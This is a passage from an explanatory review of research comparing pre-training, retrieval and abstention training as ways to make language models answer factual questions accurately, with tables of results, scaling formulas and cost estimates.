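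The same skill was hard to add after pre-training. The models trained on error-free text already carried some information about their mistakes. A small added component could detect from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to calculate. It was 99% accurate overall but flagged only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Using this signal to make the model retry a step raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning on text with corrections, which changes a small number of added weights, also helped little. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took as much text as pre-training.

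Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that corrections belong in pre-training. That is reasonable for their models, which had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, but it does not follow for commercial models, whose pre-training text includes some corrections and whose developers can afford long reinforcement learning runs. SCoRe trained Gemini to revise its answers without repeating its pre-training. Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic problems also contain everything needed to solve them, so they don't test whether a model can correct a factual error.

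In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) looked for the same behaviour in models trained on ordinary text. It tested 40 snapshots of OLMo 2, the forerunner of Olmo 3, from different points in pre-training. It gave each snapshot wrong solutions followed by "Wait," and had it continue the text. Some solutions contained errors that another model had inserted, and others were the snapshot's own failed attempts. One early snapshot, with 7 billion parameters and 198 billion tokens of training, continued a faulty count with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and then gave the answer 8.

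With more pre-training, the models became better at recovering from inserted errors in every subject. Their own errors were harder to fix. The table gives the correlation between the amount of pre-training computation and two outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship on a logarithmic scale and 0 none:

| The model's own errors on | Acknowledging the error | Reaching the right answer |
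|---|---|---|
| CruxEval (finding a program's input) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.73 | 0.09 |

On trivia, further pre-training made the models more likely to say that they had been wrong but hardly any more likely to find the right answer. This fits the argument about facts a model never learned, but each model size was tested on only 41 to 83 trivia questions. Every snapshot of that size had got these questions wrong, so they were unusually hard. The models also saw only wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have objected as readily to right ones. A developer would still have to train a model to keep its correct answers and to decline, rather than guess again, when it has no better answer.

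## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

Few experiments compare the two approaches on equal terms. A fair comparison would give both the same text to learn from or search, computing budget, questions and computation per answer, and would count wrong answers separately from refusals. Most studies hold only one or two of these constant. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 400-million-parameter model with search beat SmolLM3-3B, an open model that took about 6,700 times as much computation to pre-train. But SmolLM3-3B had to answer from memory, so much of the difference may come from access to search rather than from how either model learned.

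### Dividing one body of text between weights and a store

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, controlled the data much more tightly. They used part of a single collection of web text for pre-training and part for a document store that the finished model could draw on. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, and built stores of up to 20 billion tokens, with each smaller store a subset of the larger ones. For every question, software fetched the five closest passages, each about 900 tokens long, and put them in the prompt. The models had no training in searching or in using the passages.

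The nine tests included SimpleQA, Natural Questions and several multiple-choice sets on science and common sense. The main measure was the loss on the right answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Without retrieval, the loss followed a standard formula:

P(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pre-training tokens, both in billions. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it sees more text, while L₀ remains however large both become. For a store of R billion tokens, Singh and colleagues subtract a term for the benefit of retrieval:

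L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

C sets the size of the benefit, and η sets how quickly it rises as the store grows. A positive δ means that smaller models benefit more, and a positive ζ means that models with less pre-training per parameter benefit more. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On SimpleQA, δ was 0.81 and ζ was 0.39, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same number of training tokens per parameter would gain about 6.5 times as much from the same store. A model of the same size with ten times as many training tokens per parameter would gain about 60% less.

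The formula predicted results for held-out combinations of model size and training length with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler version, in which every model benefits equally from a given store, had an error of 7.0%, so the extra terms improve the fit only modestly.

Most of the benefit came from small stores. With one stored token per parameter, models achieved a median 91% of the largest gain, and stores up to 20 times as big added little. For the 30-million-parameter model, one token per parameter means only about 33,000 randomly chosen passages. Such a small sample of the web is unlikely to contain the answers to many obscure questions, so part of the gain probably came from passages on related subjects, which can make the right answer more likely without stating it.

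Retrieval also helped when the store held only text that the model had seen in pre-training. For models with 728 million parameters or more, these stores gave 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. The advantage of unseen text nearly vanished as pre-training per parameter increased. Evidently, the models could not use much of their pre-training text without retrieval.

Singh and colleagues also calculated how many pre-training tokens each stored token could replace:

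σ = (D_eff − D) ÷ R

D_eff is the amount of pre-training that a model without retrieval would need to reach the same loss. Suppose a model trained on 20 billion tokens can retrieve from a store of 1 billion, and does as well as a model trained on 25 billion tokens without retrieval. Each stored token replaces five training tokens, so σ is 5. The break-even point, where σ is 1, came at about five training tokens per parameter. Production models train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, far beyond that point. But the benefit can be small even when σ is high. When another billion training tokens would barely help, even a slight gain from retrieval is equivalent to many training tokens. The gain per stored token shrank as models grew and was small by 3 billion parameters.

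Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. On all six multiple-choice tests for which the team could fit the formula to accuracy, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. For example, retrieved passages might raise a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 4%, and its probability for a tempting wrong answer from 5% to 8%. The model would still choose the wrong answer, even though the right one had become four times as likely. A larger model that went from 20% to 30% on the right answer, while the best wrong one stayed at 25%, would switch to the right answer. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, where a model has to write the answer itself, the share of exact answers hardly varied, so raising the right answer's probability seldom produced a correct response.

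The tests gave no credit for declining to answer, so none of these measures is a hallucination rate. The retrieval method was also fixed, so the results probably understate how much search can help a model trained to use it.

### Larger models and the same text twice

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, ran a similar experiment on larger models, with the same data sets for pre-training and retrieval. They tested the models on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement:

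| Parameters | MMLU, no retrieval | MMLU, with retrieval | Pre-training compute needed to match retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times as much |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

These multiples leave out the computation used for retrieval. The gain in accuracy fell from 12 points to under 6 as the models grew, but it rose with size in Singh and colleagues' experiment, whose largest model was half the size of the smallest one here. Perhaps very small models cannot use a retrieved passage well and very large ones have already learned much of what it contains, so the gain peaks in between. This is only a guess, because the tests and retrieval methods also differed.

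Retrieval had a much bigger advantage on obscure facts. Adding retrieval and a second model to rank the passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.5% to 74.0%. Lin and colleagues' full-scale Active Reading reached 23.5% with a model of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of Llama, but the gap is 50.5 percentage points.

Better source text raised accuracy without any change to the model. Common copies of Wikipedia lose tables and information boxes when converted to plain text. With a more complete conversion, accuracy from Wikipedia alone rose from 55.4% to 69.0%, though the better copy was also more recent than the worst one. When Fang and colleagues added the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA lists as sources, accuracy reached 85.2%. An earlier study, *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*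 (2024), had also found that a larger datastore can improve results for the same training budget.

### Why models lose rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why text that a model has already read is still worth storing for retrieval. The researchers counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is approximate, because in a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

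To check that the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run. It changed little on questions with few, which the first model mostly could not answer either. The rare questions were not inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant page did best on the rarest ones, and so did models given the right paragraph.

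Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM's sizes that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. That projection assumes one way of training, and models can do better than it predicts when the training data is changed, as in Active Reading.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and ranked them by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 on these questions.

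Across all of PopQA, however, adding one retrieved passage corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and made 10% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of seven points. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases it corrected, but in only 14% of the cases it made wrong. The harm fell mainly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 already knew. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved a passage only when the subject's page views, a crude signal of what a model is likely to know, were below a threshold. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike.

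### Learning new documents or looking them up

Facts that appear after pre-training allow a cleaner test, since no model can have learned them already. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023 and had GPT-4 write 910 four-option questions about them. They then either trained three models on the articles or let the models retrieve from them:

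| Model, 7B | No articles | Trained on articles | Trained with ten paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrase training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval performed much better than training on the articles, and that training made all three models worse at using retrieved text. The conditions favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the retrieval store. The training was also light, at no more than five passes over the text. Accuracy rose with every extra paraphrase in the training data, which suggests that more paraphrases could have raised it further.

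*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took training much further, using a 70-billion-parameter model to turn 265 stories into 700 million tokens of training material, about 400 times the original text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on rewritten documents, or only on questions and answers, stopped improving before it matched retrieval. When trained on an equal mixture of the two, the model answered 67.0% of questions about the stories correctly and beat retrieval by a reported 2.6% in relative terms, or less than two percentage points.

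After a further refinement that focused each rewritten document on one question, training beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. Combining training and retrieval did better still, scoring 9.1% higher in relative terms than retrieval alone. Ovadia and colleagues had found the opposite, with their trained models becoming worse at using retrieved text.

The mixture of documents and questions seems to have worked partly because questions and answers teach a model how to recall what it has read. When Han and colleagues replaced the questions about the stories with questions about unrelated medical records, the model still did better than with story documents alone. So a model may need a trained behaviour to recall even the knowledge stored in its weights.

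Matching retrieval this way takes a lot of computation. They estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as much generated text as original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token in training and two for each token that a model reads or writes. On that basis, generating the 700 million tokens and training on them takes as much computation as reading 4,000 extra tokens for each of about 2 million questions, or more than 7,000 questions per story. A company with a fixed set of heavily used documents might reach this number, but few others would. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) extends the comparison to questions that combine several facts.

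### Learning to search early or late

Ponkshe and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a model should learn to search during pre-training or afterwards. A small annotator model finds places in ordinary web pages where a search would help predict the text that follows. At each place, it writes a query using only the text up to that point, and software inserts the query and the search results into the page. A new model then trains on these pages, starting from random weights. As in Zhao and colleagues' limited memory models, the loss excludes the retrieved text. But the queries are free text, so the model can use an ordinary search engine instead of a special database.

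For each model pre-trained with search, Ponkshe and colleagues pre-trained an ordinary one with the same design and about the same computation. The ordinary models answered fewer questions correctly even when they received the same search results, so part of the search-trained models' advantage came from reading the results better. After both kinds were fine-tuned on conversations that included many searches, the ordinary models still did not fully catch up, and the remaining gap was widest for small models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with search pre-training matched or beat an ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter one on every test of knowledge.

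This is the best evidence so far that a small amount of post-training cannot replace everything that pre-training can teach about search. But the fine-tuning used only about 53,000 conversations and none of the reinforcement learning that improved Search-R1. A longer course of reinforcement learning might close the gap. The software also forced every model to begin with a search, so the tests do not show which kind of model is better at detecting when a search is needed. The search-trained models were more likely to follow retrieved text that contradicted established facts, which helps when a fact has changed but does harm when the text is wrong.

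### Knowledge and guessing

Most of these comparisons report right answers and say little about how often a model makes something up. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share a of the questions and guesses on a share g of the rest. If every guess is wrong, the error rate is

(1 − a) × g

A developer can reduce the error rate by raising a or by lowering g:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
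|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 50%, guesses on 80% of the rest | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Knows 66%, guesses on 80% of the rest | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Knows 50%, guesses on 30% of the rest | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Search finds 60% of the missing answers; guesses on 80% of the rest | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| The same search; guesses on 30% of the rest | 80% | 6% | 14% |

Cutting the guessing removes far more errors than raising knowledge to 66%, even though it adds no knowledge. Knowledge alone would reduce errors to 15% only if the model knew 81% of the answers. But the more cautious model leaves a third of the questions unanswered. It is more useful than the model that knows 66% only if an error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might in medicine.

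The calculation assumes that a model trained to guess less still gives as many right answers as before. KARL came close to this, while models trained with TruthRL's rewards usually gave fewer. The guessing rate is roughly the hallucination rate that AA-Omniscience reports.

Fine-tuning does not easily improve a model's accuracy or its judgment about when to decline a question. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) describes two attempts with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 7,839 questions. Fine-tuning the model to recall facts cut its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%. When fine-tuned to abstain, it declined 63.7% of the questions it should have declined, but only 56.7% of its refusals were warranted.

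### Cost, delay and updating

The approaches also differ in when a developer has to pay for them and in how well they cope with change:

| | Better pre-training | Search | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before use | A large training run | An index, and usually some post-training | A short training run |
| Extra cost per answer | None | Finding and reading documents | Almost none |
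| Extra delay | None | Often substantial | Almost none |
| Adding a new fact | More training | A new document | Not possible |
| Use offline | Yes | Only with a local store, which goes out of date | Yes |

Building the index can take more computation than pre-training a small model. Software usually finds passages with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. Singh and colleagues' embedding model had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the language models it served. Indexing the largest store took about a quarter of the computation needed to pre-train the 3-billion-parameter model. For the 30-million-parameter model, indexing even a much smaller store took nearly 12 times as much computation as pre-training. The largest index occupied about 4 gigabytes and its text up to 80, which would fit on a laptop, but offline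 use would also require the embedding model.

After that, retrieval adds computation to every question. A million questions used about 2% as much computation as pre-training the 1- or 3-billion-parameter model, so retrieval would use more than pre-training after roughly 50 million questions. This threshold rises with the amount of training text. By the same rule of thumb, it would be about 11 billion questions for a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 was. A popular chatbot could receive that many questions, though a specialist tool might never do so.

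Retrieved text also slows answers. It nearly doubled the response time of one 6-billion-parameter model that Mallen and colleagues tested. Retrieving only for less popular subjects halved their GPT-3 costs, but saved at most 9% of the time on the models they ran themselves.

Two AI researchers, Florian Brand and Maksym Andriushchenko, disagreed in July 2026 about how much these costs matter. Brand argued that only results with search matter. Andriushchenko replied that searching for every statement costs too much.

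Brand's position makes sense for a single factual question when a search engine is available, because retrieval adds many right answers about obscure subjects. Andriushchenko's objection applies more to long answers. If Singh and colleagues' largest model wrote a 500-token answer containing 20 factual statements, one retrieval would take about ten times as much computation as writing the answer, and a separate retrieval for each statement would take about 200 times as much. A real system would use less, because one page can support several statements.

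A system can also save money by searching only when the model is uncertain, as Gul and colleagues trained theirs to do. Users then still depend on the model's built-in knowledge when it doesn't search, and on how well it detects gaps in that knowledge.
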